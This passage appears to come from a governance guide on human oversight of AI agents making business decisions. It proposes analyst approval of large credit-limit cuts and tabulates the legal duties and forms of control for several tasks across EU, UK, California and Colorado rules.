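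> When the agent proposes a cut of more than 10%, or one that takes the limit below the current balance, the system holds the cut until a trained credit analyst opens the customer's file and approves, changes or rejects it. She doesn't need a manager's consent. The system records what she opened, her decision and her reason. If analysts reject more than 5% of cuts in a week, the head of credit pauses the agent, has earlier cuts checked and changes the rules before restarting it.

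The trigger is a number that software can detect, so the control does not depend on someone noticing that a cut is significant. The analyst has the file, and has the authority and time to intervene before the cut takes effect. The last sentence matters because a company can record hundreds of overrides without anyone asking why the agent keeps making the same mistake. The 10% and 5% figures are invented, and the company would have to set its own from past cases.

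Even this version can fail in practice. The company should follow one real reduction from the agent's proposal to the customer's account and check that each step happened. It should then do the same for a larger sample, including urgent cases and days when the analyst was away.

### The example company's position

| Task | Governing duty | Form of control | Open question for counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
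| Paying suppliers' invoices | Mainly contracts, bank and insurance terms, and duties to the company's owners | Policy-level control, with synchronous approval of exceptions such as new suppliers | Who bears the loss if the agent pays an impostor? |
| Rejecting applicants in the EU | Article 22 of the GDPR now; AI Act oversight from 2 December 2027 | A recruiter considers every applicant before any rejection goes out | Must a works council agree to the selection criteria? |
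| Rejecting applicants in the UK | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Either the same review, or automated rejection with safeguards | Do the CVs contain health or other special category data? |
| Rejecting applicants in California | Rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 | Automated rejection with notice, and explanations on request | Does the agent assess *solely* the ability to do the job? |
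| Lowering credit limits in the EU | Article 22 of the GDPR now; AI Act oversight from 2 December 2027 | Synchronous approval of significant cuts; policy-level control of small ones | How large must a cut be to count as significant? |
| Lowering credit limits in the UK | Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR | Policy-level control, with an explanation and human intervention on request | Can the company explain each cut accurately? |
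| Lowering credit limits in Colorado | Senate Bill 26-189 from 1 January 2027 | Policy-level control, with notice and human review on request | When is a review not "commercially reasonable"? |
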